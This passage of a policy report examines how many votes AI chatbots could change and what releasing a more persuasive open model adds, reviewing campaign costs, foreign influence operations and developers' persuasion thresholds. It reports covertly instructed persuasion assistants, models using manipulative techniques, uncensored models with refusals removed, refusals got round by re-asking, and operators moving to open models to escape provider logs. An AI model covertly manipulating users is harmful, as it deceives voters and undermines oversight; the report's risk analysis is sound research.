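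*Campaign text messages could soon get more effective — and annoying* (Javaid, 2026) reported in July that bots taught to sound like a candidate were holding personalised text conversations with voters ahead of the 2026 midterms. By late October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described campaigns as experimenting with the technique to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. These reports show that overt AI conversations are being used in real campaigns, but they do not establish that the texts changed any votes. To find out, a campaign would have to text a random part of its list with the bot, leave the rest alone, and compare the two groups afterwards.

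How voters feel about such messages matters too, since an annoyed voter may stop reading or think worse of the candidate. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research measures opinion change in people who have no choice about taking part, and ignores whether they consider AI outreach legitimate.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

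Chen and colleagues tried to put a price on getting voters into a conversation. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, then tried again with a $1 reward, and compared both with hiring participants through Prolific. The calculation is:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of one conversation ÷ share of people whose view it changes

For the share, they used the 5 points that remained about a month after their immigration experiment.

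| How people were recruited | Cost of one conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no reward | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the model accounts for only about five cents of the cost of each conversation, and nearly all the rest goes to getting people's attention. A campaign would therefore save almost nothing by using a free downloaded model.

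Chen and colleagues estimate that a conventional video advertisement costs $100 per persuaded voter, more than their estimate for the chatbot. The $100 figure depends heavily on how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey carries over to real life. They asked 12 experts and used the lowest answer, 1%. Using the median answer, 14%, would lower the cost to about $7. They did not discount the chatbot's effect at all. They acknowledge both choices, but the estimates depend too much on them to show that chatbots are cheaper.

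The numbers may also be out of date. In 2025, the chatbots were about as persuasive as the advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by three of the same researchers, found that newer models raised support for the same immigration policy by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. If recruiting people still costs the same and the same share of the effect lasts, persuading someone with a chatbot now costs about a third less.

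Changing a vote for president would cost far more. If a conversation costs $2.64 to $3.68 and has the 2.1-point effect found for Harris, each vote changed on the day of the conversation would cost $126 to $175. If 36% to 42% of those changes last a month, each one that lasts would cost roughly $300 to $490.

Reaching enough voters is a further problem. The Meta advertisement with the reward reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, a campaign would have to show the advertisement to about 130 million adults to get 1.1 million conversations. Prolific could not supply that many participants either, since it had only around 110,000 active users nationwide.

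### The argument that attention is the bottleneck

If attention is as hard to get as Simon argues, a better model would get better at persuading the people it reaches, which models already do well, but would not reach more people. The results from Meta and the field experiment support this. Fewer than one in a hundred people who saw the advertisement had even a short exchange with the chatbot, and four in ten users of the covert assistant never encountered its argument in eight weeks. In a passage that Velez and colleagues quote, the *Science* researchers conceded that it was unclear how far people would sustain demanding political discussions with AI outside a survey.

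The people whose attention is easiest to get may also be the hardest to persuade. Velez and colleagues note that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and that such people tend to hold the firmest opinions. Campaigns want to reach undecided voters who pay little attention to politics, but those voters are unlikely to spend nine minutes discussing tax policy with a chatbot.

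*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI persuasion worked outside experiments, people should be able to see it working, since every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can now get AI that out-argues expert humans. Writing two weeks after the midterms, Tadepalli found no evidence of such persuasion. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects AI to swing elections by large margins, but it counts against smaller effects only to the extent that people would notice them.

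### A worked estimate

Suppose a campaign arranges a million overt conversations in a US presidential election. The estimate below relies on five assumptions.

1. Each conversation is with a different person, and that person votes.
2. The conversations work as well as the pro-Harris ones in Lin and colleagues' experiment, where stated votes rose by 2.1 percentage points.
3. People vote as they say they will.
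4. Votes fade at the same rate as policy attitudes did in the *Science* study, so 36% to 42% of the effect is left after a month.
5. The other side does not respond with chatbots of its own.

A million conversations would change 21,000 votes (1,000,000 × 0.021) on the day they take place. A month later, about 8,000 of those changes (between 7,560 and 8,820) would remain. At Chen and colleagues' prices, the conversations would cost $2.6 million to $3.7 million.

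Suppose a million voters spend eight weeks using an assistant secretly instructed to persuade them. The field experiment did not measure votes for candidates, but its ratio of covert to overt effects gives a rough idea of how the effect on votes would compare with that of overt persuasion.

| Scenario | Calculation | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|
| Overt, same day | 1,000,000 × 0.021 | 21,000 |
| Overt, a month later | 21,000 × 0.36 to 0.42 | about 8,000 |
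| Covert, using the ratio in standard deviations | 21,000 × 0.034 ÷ 0.36 | about 2,000 |
| Covert, using the ratio in the imagined referendum | 21,000 × 1 ÷ 21 | about 1,000 |

The estimates in the covert rows need no deduction for a further month if the instructions run until polling day. These estimates are very uncertain, and the true figure could be close to zero.

Most of the assumptions make these totals too high. Some people who talk to the chatbot will not vote, rival campaigns will respond, and volunteers in a study probably listen more patiently than strangers on social media. But a vote won from the opposing candidate, rather than from a small party or an abstainer, narrows the gap between the two candidates by two votes. The total also depends on the contest. With the 5.0-point rise that Lin and colleagues found for Carney in Canada, a million conversations would change 50,000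 votes if the election were held that day and 18,000 to 21,000 if it were held a month later.

### Close races and campaigns that nobody sees

The best reply to the attention argument is that very few votes can decide an election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Velez and colleagues accept that even an effect as small as the covert one in their study could matter in a close election.

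Attention still limits what a campaign could do in such a race, because it needs to reach the right voters, not just any million people. Suppose a state has five million adults. If the campaign shows all of them an advertisement like the one offering a reward in Chen and colleagues' study, and they respond at the same rate, about 44,000 will talk to the chatbot. That would change about 930 votes on the day of the conversation, and 330 to 390 would still be changed a month later. An effect of that size could decide a race like Florida's, but hardly any statewide race is that close. The effects of conversations in the last few days before the election would fade less, though by then many people have voted or made up their minds.

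A popular chatbot's owner does not have this problem. If 50 million voters used one covertly instructed assistant, the ratios above would give 50,000 to 100,000 changed votes across the country. Although the method is weak, that is far more than most outsiders with a downloaded model could hope to change. The owner would also be much more likely to be exposed, because anyone could ask the chatbot the same questions each week and compare the answers.

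The reply to Tadepalli is that a real effect could easily go unseen. Eight thousand votes are about 0.005% of those cast in a US presidential election, far too few to detect in a poll or a national result. Private conversations leave no public trace unless someone involved shares them, and campaigns and intelligence agencies have little reason to announce what they tried. The absence of evidence therefore counts strongly against large effects but only weakly against small ones. It is also early. In October 2026, news reports still described campaigns as experimenting with AI texts.

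There is some evidence that AI conversations change what people do as well as what they tell researchers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. These donations address the concern that participants merely tell researchers what they want to hear. But the study does not show that AI could get voters' attention in the first place, because its participants were already in the conversation. They could also donate on the spot, while a vote may be weeks away.

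A model's score in a persuasion experiment is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of how many votes the model could change if its weights were released. Two groups that download the same model could have very different effects, depending on whether they have a list of phone numbers, a large following or money for advertising. There is little evidence that publishing a persuasive model would alone swing a national election. But the evidence doesn't rule out that a well-funded group could change a few hundred or a few thousand votes, and perhaps more in a referendum on a question that voters have barely considered.

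## What one more open release adds

For most groups that want to persuade voters, one more open model probably adds little. They can already pay for closed models and download good open ones, but they usually lack an audience. A new release would matter more if it let people generate much better arguments on cheap hardware, or if it drew covert operators away from closed services, where investigators have been catching them. Small additions can also build up over many releases, and comparing each model only with the previous one will not show this.

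### A method for estimating marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk, based on how computer security specialists analyse threats. The list below applies them to a developer about to publish a model slightly better at political argument than any earlier open one.

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. "AI could sway the election" is too vague. "A dozen opponents of reopening the town hospital will run chatbots that pose as worried residents" is specific enough to assess.
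2. Estimate the existing risk. The opponents could write the posts themselves, pay for leaflets or use ChatGPT.
3. List the existing defences. Social media companies remove some fake accounts, and local journalists may expose a front group.
4. Look for evidence that the model would add to the risk, given those defences. If the group cannot reach many voters, better arguments will not help it much.
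5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with any added risk. A platform could, for example, limit how often new accounts post in local groups.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether the opponents could get a similar model from another developer next month.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to judge open models as a class, so their second and third steps describe a world without them. Compared with that world, the new model would give the hospital's opponents a private tool that nobody could take away. But they can already download such a tool, so compared with today's world they would gain only slightly better arguments. The method allows either baseline, and even hypothetical ones.

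Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. The study on disinformation showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but not whether the propaganda works or what it costs to distribute. Kapoor and colleagues thought distribution would probably cost far more than writing. Chen and colleagues' later spending fits this, since nearly all of it went to finding people to talk to the chatbot.

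They found, however, that open models already added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people. Such an image harms its victim without having to change anyone's mind, unlike a political argument, which has no effect unless a voter reads it and is persuaded by it.

The method has limits, several of which Kapoor and colleagues point out. It does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks or account for the downsides of withholding a model, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. A supporter of a persuasion threshold could also object to the fourth step, because the best evidence of harm may appear only after a model's weights are published. The method doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof while that evidence is missing.

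A new release could offer a persuader better arguments, lower costs and more languages. It could also free them from account bans and a provider's logs, but earlier open models already do that. The added freedom matters only for people who still use closed services because the open alternatives aren't good enough.

### A registered campaign

Campaigns already use closed models. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes a Washington Post analysis from September, which found that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. OpenAI forbids candidates to make advertisements with its tools, but two of the 39 said in their filings that they had used the subscription for advertising. About 30 parties and political action committees had also paid OpenAI. The Republican National Committee spent the most, roughly $9,700, so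 a free model would save any of these customers very little.

Consultants told the Post that these filings understate how widely campaigns use AI. In a survey by the consultants' trade association, 57% said they used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier, though mainly for internal tasks.

OpenAI's limits on campaigning were a weak barrier. In late July and early August, Post reporters asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers, and it wrote several, but it refused the same request about a month later. It also wrote an email asking for donations to a particular candidate, then refused the same request later that day. A campaign can often get what it wants by asking again, but it would be risky to build a voter-contact system on a service that might refuse requests or close the account just before polling day.

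Campaigns that use open models don't risk being cut off by the provider, and this was true well before 2026. In 2023, OpenAI stopped the Washington company FiscalNote from pitching ChatGPT for political work. Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* reported that OpenAI was also building a tool to flag requests for large volumes of campaign text. In January 2024, OpenAI banned a start-up that had made a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums. According to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, the super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source alternative.

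CBS News reports that campaigns texting voters with AI agents before the 2026 midterms loaded the agents with approved material, and that the agents can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, adopted them despite being "personally pretty against AI". A better open model might improve the replies, but it would not give Parsi more phone numbers or make voters who distrust AI messages more willing to answer. A registered campaign also has a name and a legal address, so regulators and opponents can hold it responsible whichever model it uses.

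### A foreign influence operation

State-backed operations use both open and closed models, and the known cases suggest that they don't mainly need persuasive skill from either. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian operation whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. OpenAI rated their severity 5 and 4 out of 6, the first time it had reported a campaign it considers high-impact, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

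The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines. The Russian one, the most serious OpenAI had disrupted, ran a false research organisation in Latin America. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior. They also used it to produce some fake leaked documents, but in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content. Much of the organisation's published work was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The Russian operation therefore relied more on human work and a false identity than on a chatbot's ability to argue.

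The internal reports gave investigators information about campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia, as Huo (2026) explains in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a similar discovery in August. An investigation of AI-generated social media posts led the company to a fake Israel-based institute with plagiarised academic papers and an index that rated Russia favourably. That campaign seems to have reached only small audiences. If the operators had used downloaded models, OpenAI would have had no accounts to investigate in either case.

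The Russians behind the Latin American operation had to hide their location to use ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer in Russia. They did this even though they could have downloaded a capable open model. They may have chosen ChatGPT because it wrote better or because it was more convenient. If quality was the reason, a better open model could lead groups like this to leave closed services, and investigators would lose a valuable source of evidence. A persuasion test wouldn't measure this risk, because these groups can also use models for tasks that don't involve persuading voters, such as writing reports to their bosses.

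At least one Russian network already runs its own models. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes CopyCop, a network that set up more than 300 websites that year, many posing as local news outlets, and began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. The company found evidence that CopyCop used uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on servers that Russian military intelligence reportedly helped fund.

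These models probably had only 8 billion parameters, and they made obvious mistakes. One supposed exclusive ended with a note about what "this rewrite" was meant to achieve. Another article included a line from the model's output giving January 2023 as its knowledge cutoff. Recorded Future thinks relying on such models probably limited the network, partly because removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who very likely operates the websites, complained in January 2025 that there were "no very good models" for amplifying Russian news.

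A better small model could prevent many of these mistakes and improve the network's writing in less common languages. But CopyCop apparently kept using a small model in 2025, when much more capable open models were already available. The network may have lacked the hardware or technical skill to run anything better, and releasing another large model wouldn't have changed that.

CopyCop already had plenty of text in 2024, when it was publishing more than 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. But Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) reported that social media users shared little of its AI-generated content that year. The stories that spread widely in 2025 typically used deepfakes, forged documents or fake whistleblowers,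 and pro-Russian influencers promoted them. The AI-written articles mostly helped make the websites look like real news outlets.

### A small domestic group

Suppose the dozen opponents of the hospital have $10,000 and one member who can program. Harris worried about groups like this, which could never train a model themselves. In *Weaponising AI for political persuasion*, the security researcher Olejnik argues that covert operators will prefer to run open models on their own machines because outside providers can too easily detect and disrupt their work. Olejnik thinks a whole operation could run cheaply on a laptop.

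Existing open models would already write the group's posts. *How Far Will They Go?* (Ruiz, Serbina and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 open models from five countries by asking for social media posts in support of 90 political positions. When simply asked, most models argued for most of the positions, although nearly all the models expressed left-leaning positions more faithfully than right-leaning ones. The scores measured how well a post matched the assigned position, not whether it would persuade anyone. Judging by the Post's tests, ChatGPT would probably write many of the group's posts too, and OpenAI might never notice such a small customer.

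The group would gain mainly from better arguments, but these would win few extra votes. At the advertising prices Chen and colleagues paid, $10,000 would buy between 2,700 and 3,800 conversations. If each had the 2.1-point effect on stated votes that Lin and colleagues found for the pro-Harris chatbot, the group would change 57 to 80 votes on the day. A new model that was a tenth more persuasive would add only six to eight votes. Conversations could have a larger effect in a local referendum, but the new model would still increase that effect by only a tenth.

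This calculation assumes that the group pays for its audience. If its chatbots posed as residents in an existing community forum, they could reach people for almost nothing, and the result would depend heavily on whether the platform noticed the fake accounts. The documented cases above involve states and professional campaigns. But a few people running an open model on a laptop leave no records with an AI company, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such groups are rare.

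### The three actors compared

The table gives a rough judgement of what a new, somewhat better open model would change for each actor, compared with the models that actor can already use.

| Possible change | Registered campaign | Foreign influence operation | Small domestic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better argument | Small gain, because it can already pay for the best closed models | Small gain for operations that rely on forgeries and influencers | Moderate gain if the model runs on a laptop |
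| Lower cost | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none, because finding an audience costs far more |
| More languages | Useful for reaching some minority communities | Moderate gain where small models write badly | Usually none |
| No account to suspend | Already available | Already available | Already available |
| No logs held by a provider | Little value to a campaign that acts openly | Potentially important if better quality leads it to leave closed services | Already available, and a small group may escape notice anyway |

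For the two covert actors, the best model that runs on cheap hardware probably matters more than the best open model overall, because a company that rented them a larger model might keep logs or cut them off. So an unusually persuasive small model could add more risk than a much larger one with a higher persuasion score.

### When small additions accumulate

One objection to judging each release by its marginal risk is that every increase can look harmless while the total keeps growing. Suppose developers agree to hold back any model that moves opinion by over one point more than the best open model already available. Over the next few years they release six models, each 0.8 points more persuasive than the one before. All six pass the test, but together they raise the persuasive effect of the best open model by 4.8 points (6 × 0.8), a gain that would have failed the test if it had come from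 a single release.

The objection's arithmetic is correct, but the problem arises because the baseline moves with every release. Comparing each model with a world that has no open models, as Kapoor and colleagues originally described, avoids this problem. Developers could also compare every new model with the best open model available on a fixed date. In the example, the second release would then fail because it is 1.6 points above the fixed baseline.

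A fixed baseline can overstate what a late developer's decision changes. People already have the first five models when the sixth is ready, so withholding it prevents at most 0.8 points of the increase, and perhaps none if a competitor publishes something similar. The moving baseline is therefore better for judging what one company's decision would change, while the fixed one is better for deciding what a whole industry should be allowed to publish. If every developer uses only the moving baseline, each can truthfully point to other developers' models, and nobody is responsible for the total increase.

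GPT-2 is an early example of how hard it is to judge that total in advance. OpenAI released the model in stages from February to November 2019, starting with the smallest version, partly because it feared large-scale disinformation. Kapoor and colleagues report that the company found no evidence of misuse during those months. The delay was valuable because it gave OpenAI a chance to halt the release. But what people did with a weak model in 2019 is little evidence of what they might do with the hundreds of models that developers have published since.

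The number of changed votes may grow more slowly than the models' persuasive skill, because voters' limited attention restricts how many of them the models reach. AI companies' loss of visibility into covert operations is more likely to accumulate. Each improvement in open models gives a few more covert operators a reason to leave closed services, and they don't have to come back, because the old models remain available. Defences can improve over the same period, so the total risk need not keep rising, but platforms would have to catch these operations without an AI company's records.

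### What openness adds to research and outside checks

Kapoor and colleagues' method leaves benefits out, so a developer has to weigh them separately. One benefit specific to this subject is that open models help researchers study political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues could isolate the effect of size only by retraining open models, and Velez and colleagues' covert assistant ran on an open model by default. A downloaded model also stays available to anyone who wants to repeat a study, whereas closed developers, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, regularly retire their models.

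These benefits are marginal too, since researchers already have plenty of open models. Another one helps mainly if it is more capable than the rest. A more capable one would be useful now, because most of the evidence on how well open models persuade people about politics comes from models well behind today's best.

A developer might try to keep the research benefit without a general release by giving the weights only to approved researchers. Meta did this with its first LLaMA models in 2023, and the weights soon leaked.

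Outside researchers can also check open models for political slant more easily than closed services. Many audits of closed chatbots send questions through a programming interface, but the product that voters use also has a memory of past conversations and its own standing instructions. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers tested the product itself by recruiting 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races and having a browser extension ask political questions from their own accounts. The audit ran from 31 October to 3 November, the last days before the midterms.

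The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), without knowing which ones had used memory. ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the researchers subtracted that ordinary variation:

memory effect = average gap in slant between answers with memory on and off − average gap between answers with the same setting

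The effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved slightly towards the user's own party. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only two of 576 answers, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. The results are preliminary and the effect is small, but an audit through the programming interface would have missed it.

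Publishing ChatGPT's weights would only partly solve this problem. A company can publish a model and still keep the product's memory system and standing instructions private. With the weights, researchers could build their own memory system and test it on thousands of invented users, but they would be testing an imitation of what voters see. They would learn more about the product's slant from testing the product itself, as they did through the accounts these participants lent them, than from another open release.

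## What developers' own safety rules say about persuasion

Few developers have a written rule under which persuasive ability could stop an open release. OpenAI adopted one in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. Google DeepMind has one, with an exception for publishing weights. A Chinese framework sorts models into coloured warning zones, and most of the models tested for persuasion fell in the middle zone. Several companies listed "harmful manipulation" among their risks by mid-2026, but OpenAI sets no threshold for it and Google DeepMind gives no number. Most of the companies that publish the strongest open models are missing from the best-known list of safety policies.

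### OpenAI's ratings from 2023

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It rated each model low, medium, high or critical in every category. For persuasion, a low rating meant the risk was not yet significant. A model rated medium was about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an article in a reputable newspaper. A model rated high was as persuasive as a large nationwide campaign, and one rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

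By April 2025, OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium for persuasion, the highest rating at which it would release a model, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Newer models might well have rated higher. In the debate study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI out-persuaded expert debaters, who presumably argue better than a typical writer. But a nationwide campaign also has an audience, which the researchers supplied in that experiment, so OpenAI could have argued for either medium or a higher rating.

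The release limit applied to a model's rating after safeguards. For an open model, the rating before safeguards would have been the better guide, because users can remove or avoid refusals, filters and monitoring.

### Why OpenAI dropped the category

In April 2025, OpenAI adopted five criteria for deciding which AI abilities to track. The risk from an ability must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Three categories met the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model rated "high" in any of these needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "critical" also needs them during development.

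OpenAI left persuasion out because the company defines severe harm by deaths, injuries and economic losses, not because of evidence that its models persuade weakly. A changed election result may injure nobody and has no agreed monetary value, so it could hardly meet this definition however many votes a model moved.

Persuasion fits some of the other criteria better. Researchers can measure it in conversations, though not yet in elections. It is debatable whether the risk is new, since campaigns have always tried to persuade voters. A wrongly decided election is almost impossible to remedy, even if the persuasion that led to it took months.

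OpenAI now relies on other measures instead. Of these, only its rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec) can still affect a model that someone has downloaded, through the behaviour OpenAI has trained into the weights.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the removal of persuasion the big change he was "definitely not okay with". He objected partly because OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a "research category", its label for abilities, such as deliberately underperforming on tests, that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria. Keeping persuasion in that category would have been a reasonable compromise, because it would have committed OpenAI to working on better persuasion tests without letting an uncertain score block a release.

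Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, raised a different problem. Fortune reported that he wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models in its new framework, though he was glad overall that the company had updated the document. This problem matters more for open models, because OpenAI can see and limit most fine-tuning of a closed model, while a covert operator may use a fine-tuned copy of an open one. OpenAI did fine-tune gpt-oss for its own tests before publishing it, so it sometimes does more than the framework requires.

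### Manipulation returns to OpenAI's documents in 2026

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The company said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The new document lists harmful manipulation, including "election interference" and influence operations, as one of four risks.

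The document also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does, covering risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in losses. This makes little difference to persuasion, because OpenAI has not said what level of manipulative ability would meet the threshold. OpenAI describes three tiers of ability, with examples, for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but gives manipulation only a short paragraph with no tiers and calls its approach exploratory. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but is still working out how to do so for manipulation.

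OpenAI promises not to deploy any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But because its document has no tier for manipulation, outsiders cannot tell when that promise would apply to a persuasive model. The document does not mention open weights. Its closest commitment is to consider each model's "release and distribution strategy" when choosing safeguards.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety rules. In Google DeepMind's current rules, from April 2026, the threshold applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale". The company has not published a number of points, votes or people that would count as substantial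 or severe.

A model that might be close to the threshold goes through several steps.

1. The company runs "early warning" tests. It sets an alert level below the threshold, so that it has time to prepare before a later model crosses the line.
2. If a model reaches the threshold, staff develop safeguards and test how well these work.
3. They write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
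4. An internal governance body reviews the safety case and decides whether the company can release the model.
5. After release, the company can revise the safety case if it learns of misuse or other problems.

Google's examples of safeguards include training the model to behave safely, monitoring its use, suspending accounts, verifying users and fixing weaknesses as people find them. Nearly all of these depend on Google running the model. Google acknowledges in the framework that releasing weights may let people remove safeguards trained into a model.

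Google DeepMind also recommends protecting the weights of models above the threshold from theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It doesn't recommend more expensive security, because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself in other ways. The exception for open releases mentioned earlier applies only to this security requirement. An open release would still need a safety case, because the remaining risk of misuse must be acceptable.

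Google DeepMind uses two baselines. It compares a model's expected harm with what would happen in a world without generative AI when deciding whether the model crosses the threshold, but it can consider what other public models already do when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a rival's model is equally manipulative and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its release adds little risk. A model could therefore cross the threshold and still be released.

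*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at GovAI, welcomes the latest update but criticises how much it leaves to internal judgement. Google DeepMind has not specified who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. The update also added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover weapons and a model's ability to evade human control, but not manipulation. A serious effect on an election that fell short of "severe" would therefore not meet any threshold for manipulation.

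### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that was told to persuade them of a set position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, and could then donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition.

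The researchers compared the groups with an odds ratio. In an invented example, suppose that 60 out of 100 people sign a petition after talking to the chatbot and 50 out of 100 sign after reading the flashcards:

odds ratio = (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (50 ÷ 50) = 1.5

A ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot did no better than the cards. Outperforming the cards is harder than outperforming the control group in the *Science* study, which had no persuasive conversation or reading material. The ratio measures what the chatbot adds to ordinary arguments, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

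Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures. The researchers found no significant difference between the two models, and neither came near the alert level. Google DeepMind therefore concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

The newer model was found to be no more effective, but the test could have missed an improvement of several percentage points, which would matter to a campaign. At most 421 people talked to each model. If about half of the people in each group sign a petition, a comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when the difference is about 10 percentage points or more.

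Google DeepMind also measured how often its models used manipulative techniques. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether researchers told it to persuade or only asked it to help somebody decide. The company found no sign that the extra manipulation worked, and it mainly uses effectiveness to judge whether a model has reached the threshold. Effectiveness is also the more important measure for open weights. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, an outside study by the research group FAR.AI, found that Gemini 3 Pro was also more willing than its predecessor to try to persuade people of clearly harmful positions when asked, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 now almost never do.

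Outside evaluators also sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and few of its answers were overtly harmful. This is useful evidence about the closed product, but weak evidence of what the model could do if someone trained it not to refuse.

### Whether the threshold covers Gemma

Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models, which the framework does not mention by name. The framework applies to "frontier" models, which Google DeepMind defines as those whose general abilities are near or above those of its other models. A small Gemma model would usually not meet that definition. The company may also check whether less capable models need a full assessment, but it has not committed to doing so.

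Google's safety rules would cover a future Gemma model that came close to Gemini in general ability, but they might not cover one that was unusually persuasive and otherwise ordinary. This gap matters because post-training can affect persuasiveness more than model size does, and Gemma models are small enough for a covert group to run on cheap hardware.

Outside testing has not filled this gap. Liu and colleagues included Gemma 3 27B in their February 2026 study of AI risks, but not among the ten models they tested for persuasion.

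### The Chinese framework's warning zones

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing severe AI risks in 2025. The laboratory uses it to assess seven risks, including persuasion and manipulation. The definition of that risk covers large shifts of opinion through dialogue, especially when the model uses hidden or unfair influence against the target's interests. Honest persuasion can therefore count if the shift is large enough.

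The framework has two lines, which divide models into three zones.

| Zone | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line, an early warning | Routine deployment with continued monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the two lines | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Red | Above the red line, an intolerable risk | Suspend development, deployment or both |

Assessors place a model in a zone by considering the setting where people use it, who or what might cause harm, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. In the laboratory's July 2025 report, no model crossed a red line for any risk, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they influenced human participants effectively.

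Publishing weights is close to the opposite of controlled deployment, so a strict reading of the yellow zone would rule out an ordinary open release for most of the models tested, some of which were already open. But the framework is a proposal for developers, and the laboratory cannot impose it on Alibaba or Moonshot.

The laboratory has since changed what it measures. In the persuasion chapter of the 2026 update, Liu and colleagues report how often models persuaded other AI models, including in the simulated vote described earlier. They warn of "critical safety risks" but do not assign models to zones. Since AI voters agree too readily, these success rates would be a poor basis for moving a model from yellow to red.

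### xAI and a word game

xAI's June 2026 framework lists harmful manipulation as a main risk, alongside offensive cybersecurity and loss of control. Before releasing Grok 4.20 in April, xAI tested for manipulation using OpenAI's MakeMeSay game, in which one model has 15 turns to get a second model to say a secret codeword. The first model loses if it says the word itself or if the second model guesses what the word is.

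Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of the smaller Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) calls the game particularly simple and concludes that a model that plays it badly does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

The evidence suggests that the game does not measure an easier form of the same skill, so that conclusion does not seem justified. Steering a conversation towards a particular word takes stealth, while the political chatbots in other studies mostly persuaded people openly, with many factual claims. A model can evidently be good at open persuasion even if it is bad at stealthy steering. Grok 4 also won few games, yet it raised people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20.9 points in the experiment by Costello and colleagues.

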